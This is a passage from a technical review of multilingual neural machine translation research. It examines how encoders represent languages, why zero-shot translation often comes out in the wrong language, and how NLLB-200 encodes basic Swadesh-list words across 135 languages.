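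Unrelated data can also produce a positive score. For two unrelated sets of vectors with $k$ retained directions each, the squared correlations over $n$ sentences average about $k/n$. With 500 directions and 3,000 sentences, that average is 0.17, or correlations of roughly 0.4. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, recommend shuffling the examples in one set many times, recalculating the score each time, and counting only what exceeds these chance values. They found that SVCCA depends little on a model's width if it keeps a small fixed number of directions, but the 99% rule lets that number vary. Kudugunta and colleagues report no shuffled baseline, so their absolute scores are hard to interpret. Their rankings of languages within one layer are more reliable than trends across layers, which could partly reflect a change in the number of directions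 kept.

Specialists disagree about whether SVCCA is the right tool. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of an image network from different random starting points and tried to match up their layers by similarity. SVCCA picked the corresponding layer 9.9% of the time, compared with 99.3% for their own score, CKA, which compares the similarities between examples in one set of representations with those in the other. On transformers, however, all the scores they tried gave meaningful results. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, object to using either score to compare languages inside one model, where each coordinate already corresponds to itself and needs no matching. They also found a multilingual language model in which CKA was close to zero in the upper layers while SVCCA and a related score were between 0.5 and 0.8. In those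 layers, a nearest-neighbour search among 10,000 French sentences still found the right translation for more than half of the English ones, so CKA was misleading in this case.

### Families, branches and scripts

Kudugunta and colleagues used the scores to draw a map on which similar languages lie close together. On the map for translation into English, the encoder's representations formed Slavic, Germanic, Romance, Indo-Aryan and Dravidian groups, with some outliers. Finer divisions within the groups also matched linguists' classifications. Among the Turkic languages, for example, Turkish and Azerbaijani lay apart from Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Kazakh.

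A flat map can distort distances, but the researchers also list some languages' nearest neighbours by SVCCA score:

| Language | Nearest at the embedding layer | Nearest at the top of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Catalan, Galician, Portuguese, Italian, Romanian | Catalan, Portuguese, Galician, Italian, French |
| Urdu | Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto, Hindi, Gujarati | Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi |
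| Yiddish | Lao, German, Thai, Hmong, Korean | German, Norwegian, Danish, Portuguese, Macedonian |
| Basque | Indonesian, Javanese, Portuguese, Frisian, Norwegian | Portuguese, Spanish, Galician, Italian, Bosnian |

Spanish, which has a great deal of training data, has sensible nearest neighbours from the embedding layer onward. The embedding-layer neighbours of Yiddish, a Germanic language in Hebrew script, are mostly nonsense, but at the top of the encoder its three nearest are Germanic. Sindhi and Pashto, which share Urdu's Arabic script in this data, are among Urdu's three nearest neighbours at the embedding layer. Neither is in the top-layer list, where Hindi, Urdu's closest relative, comes first. The researchers saw the influence of script weaken in the Slavic and Turkic languages too. These separated to some extent into Roman and Cyrillic groups at the embedding layer, and the family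 groups became tighter higher up.

Script did not dominate similarity between languages, even at the embedding layer. Many linguists treat Serbian and Croatian as one language. Although the training data had Serbian in Cyrillic and Croatian in Roman letters, the two were each other's nearest neighbours at the embedding layer and coincided at the top of the encoder. Tajik and Persian, written in Cyrillic and Arabic script respectively, almost coincided at the embedding layer.

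Kudugunta's team concluded that Serbian and Croatian cluster purely because their words are used in similar ways, since the two languages share no subword tokens. The test sentences may also contribute, because their Serbian and Croatian translations match almost word for word. When a word appears in one, its counterpart appears in the other, so even with random embeddings the sentence averages would vary together to some degree, and SVCCA would detect a correlation. Testing an untrained model would show how large this effect is, but the researchers report no such test.

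### Grammar, vocabulary or web data

Related languages tend to share both grammar and vocabulary, so one cannot tell from clusters that follow language families which of the two the model has picked up. Kudugunta and colleagues measured linguistic similarity only by membership of a family or branch. They concede that the web data may also affect the clusters. Languages with a common script may belong to the same political bloc, which influences what people write about online. For such reasons, they call a rigorous comparison "exceedingly difficult".

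Shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation, given Serbian and Croatian. The four Dravidian languages in the data also form a group, although each has its own script, and Hindi is closer at the embedding layer to Gujarati than to Marathi and Nepali, which share its script. Common ancestry cannot be the whole explanation either, because Basque has no known relatives, yet its four nearest neighbours at the top of the encoder are Romance languages, three of them from the Iberian peninsula. The researchers attribute this to borrowed words or long contact.

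The position of Sinhala, an Indo-Aryan language of Sri Lanka, is harder to interpret. At the embedding layer it groups with its relatives, but at the top of the encoder it groups with the Dravidian languages, and its nearest neighbour is Tamil. This may reflect language contact, since Sinhala and Tamil speakers have shared the island for over a thousand years and Tamil has influenced Sinhala's vocabulary and grammar. But it may also reflect websites in the two languages covering the same local politics, which Kudugunta's team could not rule out.

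The vectors that translation models learn for source-language tags, one per language, give some evidence on the role of grammar. In *Bridging Linguistic Typology and Multilingual Machine Translation with Multi-View Language Representations*, Oncevay, Haddow and Birch (2020) clustered these vectors into a family tree and counted the edits needed to turn it into a published tree of 17 Indo-European languages. They did the same with vectors of 103 syntactic features from a database, such as whether adjectives precede nouns. They normalised the edit count to a scale from 0, for identical trees, to 1.

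| Vectors | Languages in the tree | Edits | Normalised distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax database | 17 | 30 | 0.45 |
| Learned from TED talks, 53 languages | 15 | 15 | 0.26 |
| Learned from TED talks, 23 languages | 12 | 35 | 0.62 |
| Learned from Bible translations | 16 | 35 | 0.54 |
| Syntax database and 53-language vectors combined | 17 | 10 | 0.15 |

The vectors from the 53-language model reproduced the tree better than the syntax features did, so the model probably captured something about language families beyond grammar. The vectors had not captured all of the grammar, because adding the syntax features improved the result further. The two other sets of learned vectors did worse than the syntax features, so this ability depends on how the model is built and trained. The published tree is also based on shared vocabulary, which favours vectors that reflect vocabulary. To separate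 the causes, researchers would have to change one at a time, for example by training on texts with matched subjects or by rewriting one language in another's script.

### Changes from layer to layer

When the model translated into English, the source languages became more similar from the embedding layer to the top of the encoder. Kudugunta and colleagues take this to mean that the encoder moves towards a common representation, but they describe the top layer as "far from perfectly aligned" and suggest that the languages may occupy only partly overlapping subspaces. All these sentences carried the same English tag, so the remaining differences come from the source languages. The shared target also makes the growing similarity weaker evidence for an interlingua than it seems, because the encoder may have learned to prepare sentences for translation into English rather than to represent them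 in a way that would suit any target language.

Translation out of English showed the reverse trend. The encoder received the same English sentences for each target language, but their representations grew further apart with each layer. Only the tag in front of the sentence differed, so it must have caused the divergence. Self-attention in the first layer can add part of the tag's vector to every word of the sentence, and each later layer can increase the resulting difference. The tag has to affect the encoder's output, because the decoder gets no tag and has no other way to identify the target language.

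The fall in the SVCCA score suggests that the target-language tag changes different sentences in different ways, as it would if the encoder were already adapting their content to the target language. If the encoder only added the same "French" vector to every sentence, the score would not fall, because SVCCA ignores constant shifts. The fall is therefore strong evidence that the encoder's output was not an interlingua.

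Kudugunta's team repeated the comparison token by token instead of averaging over sentences, and the result held only in part. The English representations again diverged through most of the encoder, but not at the top layer, and the languages formed less distinct clusters. The team suspects that the token-level method caused the discrepancy. It is not obvious why it would, since the English tokens are identical for every target language and can be matched exactly. The later study by Qu and colleagues, whose models had the same tag placement, supports the main finding.

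Similarly, when the decoder wrote English, its representations varied with the source language, and the variation increased in higher layers. The researchers relate this to earlier work showing that a text's source language can often be guessed from its translation. They conclude that representations in such a model change gradually from source to target, without a sharp boundary between encoder and decoder.

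### Which languages survive fine-tuning

In a second experiment, Kudugunta and colleagues fine-tuned the trained model on a single language pair, always into English, for 40,000 steps. They did this separately for 12 pairs according to the main text, although the appendix lists 18. For every language, they then calculated the SVCCA score between its representations at the top of the encoder before and after fine-tuning, and measured the change in BLEU.

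High-resource languages such as Chinese, German, Russian and Italian kept almost the same representations whatever language the model was further trained on. The representations of other languages changed less when the new training was on a related language. The Turkic languages stayed largely the same after training on Turkish or Kyrgyz, the Romance languages after training on Spanish or Catalan, and the Slavic languages after training on Ukrainian, Serbian or Russian. Unrelated low-resource languages changed more. The exception was training on Nyanja, a Bantu language of southern Africa, which changed all languages to roughly the same extent. The embeddings hardly changed in any run, with correlations above 0.98, and the later layers of both encoder and decoder changed most.

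Languages whose representations changed more also tended to lose more BLEU. The changed representations may not have caused the loss, because fine-tuning also altered the decoder. Pairing the old encoder with the new decoder, and the new encoder with the old decoder, would have helped to show which change was responsible. The researchers suggest that high-resource languages divide up the representation space, and that a low-resource language shares the region of a high-resource relative if it has one. That would explain why training on a relative does little harm, but similar input could also explain it. Catalan sentences resemble Spanish ones, so training on Spanish also teaches the model much of what it needs for Catalan.

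The experiment covers a comparatively mild case, since English remained the target language. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, Liu and Niehues (2025) tested source and target languages separately. They fine-tuned several general language models and two sizes of M2M-124, a translation model for 124 languages. Forgetting increased with the amount of new training data and decreased with model size. After fine-tuning on 117,000 sentence pairs, the language model Llama 3 8B even improved on source languages missing from the new data, from 81.1 to 82.8 COMET.

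In their larger experiment, Liu and Niehues further trained both M2M-124 models on 54 million sentence pairs, pairing English with Javanese, Malay or Tagalog and leaving out the related language Indonesian. Both models lost much of their ability to translate into Indonesian, so the protection that Kudugunta's team found within families does not extend to target languages. The loss probably occurred because the Indonesian tag was absent from the new training data and the models stopped responding to it properly. To test this explanation, the researchers fine-tuned a small version of the language model Qwen2.5 once with tags and once with written instructions that named the target language. On translation into Indonesian, it averaged 60.9 COMET with tags and 65.3 with instructions.

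## Why translation fails between languages never paired in training

Zero-shot translation is a stricter test of an interlingua than any similarity score. Models trained only on pairs that include English usually do badly on it, often because they produce text in the wrong language.

Qu, Ding and Watanabe (posted in 2024, published in 2025) argue that zero-shot translation fails when the encoder does not fully move a sentence into the target language's region of the representation space. Other researchers want the encoder to become more language-neutral. Whichever view is right, the choice of training directions also has a large effect.

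### Output in the wrong language

In *On the Off-Target Problem of Zero-Shot Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023) trained a model on English paired with ten other languages, then gave it a French sentence with a tag specifying German as the target language. The model translated the sentence accurately, but into English instead of German.

Across 90 zero-shot directions, 29% of this model's outputs were in the wrong language. Of these, 77% were in English and 15% were copies of the source. Scarce data explains only part of the problem. The wrong-language rate was highest between low-resource languages (50%), but it was higher between high-resource languages (27%) than from a high-resource language into a low-resource one (21%).

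The accurate English translation shows that the meaning of the French sentence reached the decoder and that only the choice of output language failed.

The bias towards English probably comes from the training data. When every training pair includes English, every non-English source sentence is paired with an English translation, so the model can learn to write English without using the tag. *Rethinking Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a model that was trained only on German-to-English and English-to-French text and failed to translate German into French. Training it to also restore corrupted sentences in their own language broke the link between non-English sources and English output, and the model then scored 31.1 BLEU from German to French.

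The kind of error also depends on where the target-language tag is placed. On OPUS-100, a dataset of 100 languages, *LCS* found that a model with the tag in the encoder wrote in the source language 39% of the time and in English 4% of the time. A model with the NLLB layout, which puts the tag in the decoder, wrote in the source language 0.4% of the time and in English 72% of the time. Much of the source-language output came from training pairs whose target side was in the wrong language. Removing these pairs cut it to 2.5%, but the model with the NLLB layout still wrote in English 58% of the time. Its outputs also drifted towards English as they went on, which suggests that a tag at the start of the decoder's text loses influence as the text grows.

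Chen and colleagues suspected that shared subword tokens make it harder for the decoder to keep languages separate. Giving each language its own decoder vocabulary cut the wrong-language rate from 29% to 5%, but enlarged the model from 308 to 515 million parameters. A version that splits only the most widely shared tokens adds fewer parameters and cut the rate to 8%. *Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2025) reports that this version helped much less on a harder benchmark of 41 languages, where the rate fell from 48% to 43%.

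### A sentence translated into itself

Earlier studies compared one translation direction with another. If a model's representations for English-to-German and Portuguese-to-German translation are similar, they may both be language-neutral, or they may both resemble the model's representations of German. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how the model represents German.

Qu and colleagues get this baseline from identity pairs, in which the model translates a sentence into the language it is already in. A German sentence with a German tag involves no other language, so they treat its representation as the model's best representation of German. If Portuguese-to-German representations get closer to it layer by layer, the encoder is moving them towards German.

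Qu and colleagues checked that the models could handle identity pairs, which were absent from training. German-to-German scored 61.0 BLEU, compared with 36.6 for English-to-German, and Portuguese-to-Portuguese scored 72.0, compared with 46.2 for English-to-Portuguese. Copying text scores higher than translating it anyway, so the gap overstates the models' command of these languages. Turkish-to-Turkish scored 36.6, which makes it a less reliable baseline than the others.

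The main experiments used transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers and the target tag in the encoder. Qu and colleagues trained one model on Europarl-15, which has 15 European languages and about 189,000 sentence pairs per direction, and another on TED-19, which has a more varied set of 19 languages and 6.6 million pairs in total. Every training pair included English.

To compare two inputs, they averaged the token vectors of each and applied a version of SVCCA that scores one pair of sentences at a time:

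$$\rho=\frac{\langle W^a\bar h^a,\;W^b\bar h^b\rangle}{\lVert W^a\bar h^a\rVert\,\lVert W^b\bar h^b\rVert}$$

Here $\bar h^a$ and $\bar h^b$ are the averaged vectors with their minor directions removed, and $W^a$ and $W^b$ are SVCCA's linear maps. The final score is the average of $\rho$ over the test sentences.

The paper is unclear about which data the maps are fitted to. A single pair of vectors would not be enough, since for any two non-zero vectors there is a linear map that turns one into the other. The average also includes the tag's own vector, which makes two inputs with the same tag more similar. But this effect is already present in the bottom layer, so it cannot explain a similarity that increases in higher layers.

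### From source to target inside the encoder

Qu and colleagues made three comparisons at every encoder layer, illustrated here with German and Portuguese. All the sentences have the same meaning, so in an interlingua all three scores would be equally high.

| German-to-German compared with | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese-to-German | source language | rises through the encoder and is clearly highest in layers 5 and 6 |
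| German-to-Portuguese | target tag | lower in the top layers |
| Portuguese-to-Portuguese | both | close to the score for German-to-Portuguese, and higher at some layers |

Near the top of the encoder, the target tag mattered more than the source language. When the tags differed, the representations of two copies of the same German sentence were hardly more alike than those of a German sentence and its Portuguese translation. The pattern was the same with eight and ten encoder layers.

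In one check, the researchers removed some training directions so that Italian appeared only as a source and Dutch only as a target. The trend towards the target language remained, but the source language had more influence than before. How much the source language influences the encoder therefore depends partly on the training directions.

The move was incomplete for zero-shot directions. In t-SNE plots, the identity pairs of different languages occupied separate regions, as did translations from English, but zero-shot translations were mixed together around the translations into English. Chen and colleagues had similarly found that when they encoded French sentences with different target tags, most of the representations overlapped with those for French-to-English. This would explain why the decoder so often produces English, although t-SNE plots alone cannot show how much the regions overlap.

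The target regions may also have much in common. Qu and colleagues plotted the tokens of one sentence about social networking sites in several languages. Tokens with the same meaning clustered at the encoder's output, with an overall variance of 0.09 when every version had the English tag and 0.13 when each had its own language's tag. The variance was 1.45 at the embedding layer. Most of the alignment seems to remain when the target changes, although this is a single sentence and layers can differ in scale.

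### Two remedies and their gains

If incomplete transfer causes the failures, pushing representations further towards the target language should help. Qu and colleagues' first remedy, LoLE, adds a learned vector for the target language to every token in the fifth encoder layer. It changes only 128 of the 512 numbers in each token's vector, to preserve most of the content.

The other remedy, LCLR, is an extra training loss for the lower decoder layers, where the researchers had found that languages were poorly separated. For each sentence in a training batch, it compares the averaged decoder vector with that of a sentence in the same target language, giving a cosine similarity $s^+$, and with up to 30 sentences in other target languages, giving $s_i^-$:

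$$\mathcal L_{\text{LCLR}}=-\sum\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+\sum_i e^{s_i^-}}$$

The loss falls when the representations of sentences in the same target language move closer together and those of sentences in different target languages move apart, regardless of meaning. The table gives zero-shot BLEU, with the percentage of outputs in the wrong language in brackets. "Alignment" is the researchers' reproduction of a 2021 method by Xiao Pan and colleagues, which trains the encoder to produce similar outputs for sentences that are translations of each other.

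| Model | Europarl-15 | TED-19 | OPUS-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.65 (1.3) | 11.98 (4.1) | 5.04 (70.4) |
| Alignment | 25.25 (1.0) | 13.45 (3.6) | 6.42 (58.3) |
| LoLE | 26.09 (0.7) | 13.20 (3.7) | 7.92 (50.1) |
| LCLR | 25.71 (0.8) | 12.12 (3.9) | 5.11 (68.5) |
| LoLE and LCLR | 26.20 (0.7) | 13.31 (3.7) | 7.97 (55.1) |

The two remedies together changed scores in trained directions by less than 0.2 BLEU, while alignment lowered them by about one BLEU on TED-19. On Europarl-15, the wrong-language rate fell by 0.6 percentage points. Even if the corrected sentences went from a score of zero to an average score, they would add only about 0.15 BLEU, a tenth of the 1.55 BLEU gain. The remedies must therefore have also improved translations that were already in the right language. On OPUS-100, more than half the outputs were still in the wrong language.

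The gains were also larger where the remedies had separated the languages more, with an average correlation of 0.77 across non-English target languages. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because both remedies affect the whole model during training.

### Encoders that never receive the target tag

All the layer-by-layer results come from models with the target tag in the encoder. They cannot hold in the same form for NLLB-200, M2M and mBART50, which have the tag in the decoder, so any move towards the target language must happen there. Qu and colleagues also measured how far the source languages had merged in the encoders of fine-tuned M2M and mBART50. The Chinese and Arabic identity pairs had a similarity of 80 out of 100 in M2M and 64 in mBART50, so the merging was incomplete.

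Such models may still benefit from information about the target language. Fine-tuning M2M with the two remedies, LoLE and LCLR, raised average BLEU between non-English languages by only 0.2 over ordinary fine-tuning. With mBART50, average BLEU was 5.58 after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.28 with LoLE and 9.69 with LCLR. LCLR gives the encoder no information about the target language, so the improvement did not require a target-specific encoder.

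Results from the LCS method are stronger evidence for giving the encoder information about the target language. LCS adds the target language's embedding to every token in the top encoder layers. On English-centred data, mBART, a smaller relative of mBART50, scored 3.47 BLEU in zero-shot directions after ordinary fine-tuning and 21.15 with LCS. The share of outputs in the right language rose from 5% to 86%.

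### Neutral or target-specific

Good evidence also supports language-neutral encoders. In 2019, Arivazhagan and colleagues made direct German-to-French translation as good as translation through English by pulling the encoder's representations of different languages together. *Efficient One-to-Many Translation with Joint Multi-Stream Diffusion* (2026) combined a new kind of decoder with three existing multilingual encoders. All three did about equally well in the trained directions, which were from English. On zero-shot translation from Spanish, the model scored near 28 BLEU with LaBSE, an encoder with language-neutral sentence representations, but only about 13 with XLM-R and 10 with mBERT. The gap therefore comes from the switch to a new source language, though the encoders may differ in more than neutrality.

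The two positions are partly compatible, because an encoder can merge source languages and still separate target languages. In 2021, Wu and colleagues found both effects with the tag layout that gave the best zero-shot scores. It produced the most similar representations of any layout they compared when the model translated 18 languages into Russian, and the least similar when it translated Russian into those 18. Researchers still disagree about whether the representation that reaches the decoder should depend on the target language.

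*Registering Source Tokens to Target Language Spaces* introduces a method that adds one extra token, called a register, for each source token. Each register starts as a copy of the target-language tag. The part of the model that writes the translation can attend only to these registers, so all source information must pass through a representation specific to the target language. The table shows results for the smaller models, trained on 41 languages with English-centred data. Scores are in spBLEU, a version of BLEU that uses the same tokeniser for all languages.

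| Model | Zero-shot spBLEU | Wrong language |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 5.86 | 48.4% |
| Encoder-decoder with alignment | 9.74 | 19.1% |
| Decoder only | 7.30 | 22.2% |
| Decoder only with registers | 11.05 | 4.7% |

The paper emphasises the drop from 48.4% to 4.7%, but part of that drop comes from a change in architecture. Compared with the matching plain model, alignment gained 3.9 points and registers gained 3.8. The evidence therefore favours target-specific representations for producing the right language, but not clearly for overall quality. In a t-SNE plot of the register model, source tokens were mixed across languages, but registers were separated by target. A model may well need a more neutral stage followed by a target-specific one.

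### Training on more directions

If English-centred data teaches a model to ignore the tag, adding other translation directions should help. Stap tested this with Tower, a language model built on Llama 2. Stap and Monz also published the work separately in 2025, under the title *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*. Tower's earlier multilingual training had included six of the twelve test languages, among them English, German and Chinese, but not the other six, which included Czech, Icelandic and Japanese.

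Without fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the wrong language in 65% of translations between two of the new languages, and in 44% when only one language was new. Fine-tuning on all 30 directions among the familiar languages cut these rates to 31% and 13%, although the fine-tuning data included none of the affected pairs. Fine-tuning on all 132 directions cut both rates to zero, but that data included every direction in the test.

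Each direction contributed about 2,000 sentence pairs, so training on more directions also meant training on more text. Results from the 13-billion-parameter version suggest that the choice of directions matters apart from the amount of text. Fine-tuning it on ten directions, all to or from English, raised the wrong-language rate between new languages from 39% to 80%, whereas fine-tuning on the 30 directions lowered it to 22%. Stap suspects that the larger model overfitted to the English-centred data. Increasing the number of directions from 132 to 272 had little further effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, COMET scores rose by 0.01 for pairs of new languages and fell by 0.003 for familiar ones.

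M2M and mBART50 have the same tag layout, but M2M was trained on many pairs without English. Qu and colleagues found that, before any fine-tuning, the smaller M2M model produced the wrong language in 3.7% of translations between non-English languages, compared with 43.6% for mBART50. M2M's low rate shows that a model can choose the right language without a target-specific encoder. It does not show that M2M has an interlingua, because M2M may have learned many of these directions separately.

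Stap and Monz give only thin evidence for their claim that Tower improved because the representations in its middle layers became more language-neutral. In a t-SNE plot of layer 12, translations into Czech, Polish, Swedish and Ukrainian formed one cluster, and the average distance within it fell from 0.55 to 0.47 after training on 132 directions. But the standard deviation was almost 0.3, and the clusters for Icelandic and Japanese grew wider. The translations also remained grouped by target language, as expected from Qu and colleagues' account.

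## How NLLB-200 represents the same word in 135 languages

NLLB-200's encoder receives no target-language tag, so its output depends only on the source text and its language. In 2026, Mathewson compared how the encoder of the 600-million-parameter version represents 101 basic words in 135 languages. Each representation was roughly the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, but this left almost a third of the variation unexplained. The study appeared in March, and Mathewson revised it heavily in November, adding controls that changed several of its conclusions.

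### Bare words and an English frame

The words come from the Swadesh list, a standard tool in historical linguistics. It contains concepts that languages rarely borrow words for, such as body parts, kinship terms, natural phenomena and pronouns. Mathewson collected translations in languages from 19 families and dropped six languages whose vectors were extreme outliers.

The encoder received each word in two forms. The first was the bare word, such as "agua", with the source-language tag. The second placed the word in the English sentence "I saw a ___ near the river", giving "I saw a agua near the river". In both cases, Mathewson averaged the top-layer vectors of the word's own tokens, which gave one vector of 1,024 numbers for each concept and language.

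The March version described the sentence as translated into each language, as does *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, a web page that accompanies the study. The revision describes it as an English sentence with a foreign word inserted. The correction matters because self-attention mixes the vectors of the surrounding words into the vector of the inserted word. If the same six English words surround every inserted word, the languages will look more alike than they are.

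Without context, "fly" could be an insect or a verb. A model trained on sentences is also rarely given a word alone during training.

### Concept, language and residual

Mathewson's additive model treats each vector $e_{c,\ell}$ as the sum of a grand mean $\bar e$, a concept part, a language part and a residual. With $C$ concepts and $L$ languages, the concept's part is its average over all languages, measured from the grand mean, and the language's part is its average over all concepts:

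$$\hat\mu_c=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}e_{c,\ell}-\bar e,\qquad \hat\ell=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}e_{c,\ell}-\bar e$$

The residual $\hat\epsilon_{c,\ell}$ is what remains. Any table of vectors can be split up like this, so the additive model only says something about NLLB-200 if the residuals are small. Here is an example with two concepts, two languages and two dimensions:

| Word | Vector | Grand mean | Concept | Language | Residual |
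|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | (9, 3) | (5, 5) | (3, 0) | (0, −2) | (1, 0) |
| fire | (1, 3) | (5, 5) | (−3, 0) | (0, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| agua | (7, 7) | (5, 5) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| fuego | (3, 7) | (5, 5) | (−3, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 0) |

"Water" and "fire" are 8 units apart, while "agua" and "fuego" are 4 apart. A shift that moves all Spanish words equally cannot change the distance between two of them, so the difference remains in the residual.

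The size of each part can be measured by adding up squared lengths. The cross terms cancel, which gives

$$\sum_{c,\ell}\lVert e_{c,\ell}-\bar e\rVert^2=L\sum_c\lVert\hat\mu_c\rVert^2+C\sum_\ell\lVert\hat\ell\rVert^2+\sum_{c,\ell}\lVert\hat\epsilon_{c,\ell}\rVert^2$$

In the example, the three terms are 36, 16 and 4, so the concept accounts for 64% of the variance, the language for 29% and the residual for 7%. These are the shares in NLLB-200:

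| Input | Concept | Language | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare word | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Word in the English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

The English sentence cut the language share from a quarter to almost nothing. The English words caused much of this drop, so someone who used only this input might have wrongly concluded that the encoder removes nearly all language identity. The bare words give a fairer estimate of the language shift.

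The actual shares show that the sentence not only shrank the shift but also reduced the residual relative to the concept part. If it had only shrunk the shift, the concept and residual shares would have been about 58% and 38%. The sentence may have reduced the residual by making clear which sense of a word applies, or just by giving every translation the same neighbours.

The language part also includes effects of things other than language. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models, notes that translating a text also changes its wording and its division into tokens, and therefore calls the resulting differences "language-associated variation, not pure language". Similarly, a language whose words usually split into many tokens will have a different average from one whose words stay whole, and the source-language tag also contributes to the shift.

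Mathewson also estimated how many dimensions each part effectively uses, with a measure called the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the measure is

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and $k$ if it is spread evenly over $k$ directions. It was 13.3 for the language shifts and 38.7 for the concepts, so the differences between the 135 languages occupy a fairly small part of the 1,024-dimensional space.

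### Distances with and without the language shift

Mathewson's main measure compares the distance between concepts with the distance between translations:

$$R=\frac{\text{mean distance between vectors of different concepts}}{\text{mean distance between vectors of the same concept}}$$

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity. A ratio of 1 means translations are no closer together than unrelated words. The ratio is 1.48 in the water and fire example, which uses straight-line distance. Subtracting each language's average removes the vertical gap between English and Spanish and raises the ratio to 3.

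| Input | Before subtraction | After subtraction | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare word | 1.15 | 2.46 | 2.14 |
| Word in the English sentence | 2.25 | 2.69 | 1.19 |

A permutation test put the chance level at 1.01, so translations of bare words were hardly closer together than unrelated words until Mathewson removed the language shifts. After that, the two inputs gave similar ratios. Shared spelling cannot explain the increase, because it was slightly larger, a factor of 2.27, for pairs of languages with entirely different scripts.

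Mathewson subtracted averages that came from the same 101 words. This makes the test a little too easy, but each word contributes only about 1% of its language's average, so the effect must be small.

The ratio largely follows from the variance shares, so it is not independent evidence for the additive model. Cosine distance behaves much like squared distance. Once the shifts are removed, the average squared distance between translations is proportional to the residual share, and the average squared distance between different concepts is proportional to the sum of the concept and residual shares. The expected ratio is therefore (44.7 + 29.6) / 29.6, or 2.5, for bare words and 3.0 for the English sentence, not far from the measured values.

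In *Probing Conceptual Universals*, Mathewson predicted that subtraction would at least double the ratio. It clearly did not with the original input, an English sentence. The March version suggested that the small model or the use of a single sentence might explain this. The result for bare words makes the sentence the more likely cause, because the sentence had already removed most of the shift that subtraction was supposed to remove.

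An average ratio also does not establish weak alignment, which has to hold for each individual word. Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš (2025), in *TransAlign*, came closer to testing this by passing a sentence and its translation separately through the same 600-million-parameter encoder and linking the words whose top-layer vectors were most similar. Each sentence was entirely in its own language, so no shared English context could make the vectors more similar.

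Ebing and colleagues compared the links with reference links for English paired with eight languages. When function words such as "the" were left out, the error rate was 4.0% for French, 11.8% for German, 23.4% for Hindi and 36.5% for Japanese. On six of the eight pairs, this was lower than the error rates of two tools built on the multilingual language models mBERT and LaBSE. This is good evidence that words in ordinary text tend to lie near their translations, without any correction for language. The test is easier than the one in the definition of weak alignment, though, because each word is compared only with the words of one sentence.

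### From the bottom of the encoder to the top

Mathewson measured the average cosine similarity between translations in 39 of the languages at each of the encoder's 12 layers. It rose from 0.35 in the first layer to 0.86 in the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 in the last. The March version had described a steady increase through all the layers. The similarities are not corrected for anisotropy, which can inflate them, so the trend could partly reflect all vectors becoming more similar, not just those of translations.

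This objection applies less to the ratio $R$, because crowding also shortens the distances between different concepts. With the language averages subtracted, $R$ rose sharply around the seventh layer and reached 4.01 in the last. That is well above the 2.69 for all 135 languages, so the 39 languages probably give too favourable a picture of the full set.

In the last layer, translations became slightly less similar while different concepts moved further apart. Mathewson attributes the drop in similarity to verbs and pronouns, whose grammatical details the encoder may be restoring for the decoder. Ebing and colleagues found that the last layer was clearly the best for matching words. This is consistent with the wider separation between concepts, since finding a translation depends on how close it is relative to the alternatives.

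In *DecoderLens*, Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) tested intermediate layers more directly by feeding their output to the model's decoder in place of the top layer's. With NLLB, the decoder produced good approximations of the correct translation from the middle encoder layers. The decoder was trained only on the top layer's output, so the middle layers must represent much of the sentence in a form similar to the top layer's. This result makes it more plausible that the change Mathewson saw around the seventh layer matters for translation. It does not show that the form is common to all languages, because the experiment varied the layer, not the source language.

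### Which concepts agree most

Mathewson ranked the concepts by their average similarity across all 9,045 language pairs, after correcting for anisotropy. With the English sentence, the average score was 0.58, and scores ranged from 0.91 for "night" to 0.12 for "louse". Words for people averaged 0.77 and words for nature 0.72, while pronouns had the lowest average, 0.45.

The type of concept explained 25.4% of the variation in scores. Similar spelling explained 1.2%, but Mathewson measured spelling only in languages that use the Latin alphabet and measured representations in all 135 languages.

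Pronouns may score low partly because the template "I saw a ___ near the river" calls for a noun, so inserting a pronoun makes it ungrammatical ("I saw a we near the river"). Ambiguity in English, the language in which the concepts were defined, also makes the ranking less reliable. "Bark", "lie" and "fly" all scored low. If a language has separate words for the bark of a tree and the bark of a dog, only one of them can represent the concept, while the English vector may blend both senses.

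Rankings with and without the sentence correlated at 0.87, so the sentence alone does not explain the order. The scores changed by 0.128 on average. The March version called this difference insignificant, but its p-value of about $10^{-28}$ means the difference is statistically significant.

Mathewson had also expected the basic vocabulary to agree more across languages than modern words such as "telephone", "university" and "democracy". The modern words scored higher, at 0.89 against 0.80 before the anisotropy correction. Many of them are loanwords that look alike in dozens of languages, so the encoder receives similar tokens.

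For a fairer comparison, Mathewson matched concrete nouns from the Swadesh list with other concrete nouns whose spelling varied as much between languages. The Swadesh nouns now scored higher, by about half a standard deviation. They also split into fewer tokens (1.73 per word compared with 2.21), and Mathewson concludes that this explains their higher scores. The result is therefore better evidence of how the model represents short, frequent words than of concepts universal to human thought.

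### Language history, shared meanings and colours

Three further tests compare the encoder's geometry with data from linguistics. For language history, Mathewson used a database of phonetically spelled word lists to measure how different the basic words of any two languages sound. Across 88 languages, the rank correlation between these distances and the encoder's distances was 0.13 with the English sentence and 0.24 with bare words, both below the predicted value of more than 0.3.

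The overall correlation hides large differences between groups:

| Pairs of languages | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Same subfamily, such as French and Spanish | 0.65 |
| Different branches of Indo-European, such as English and Russian | 0.10 |
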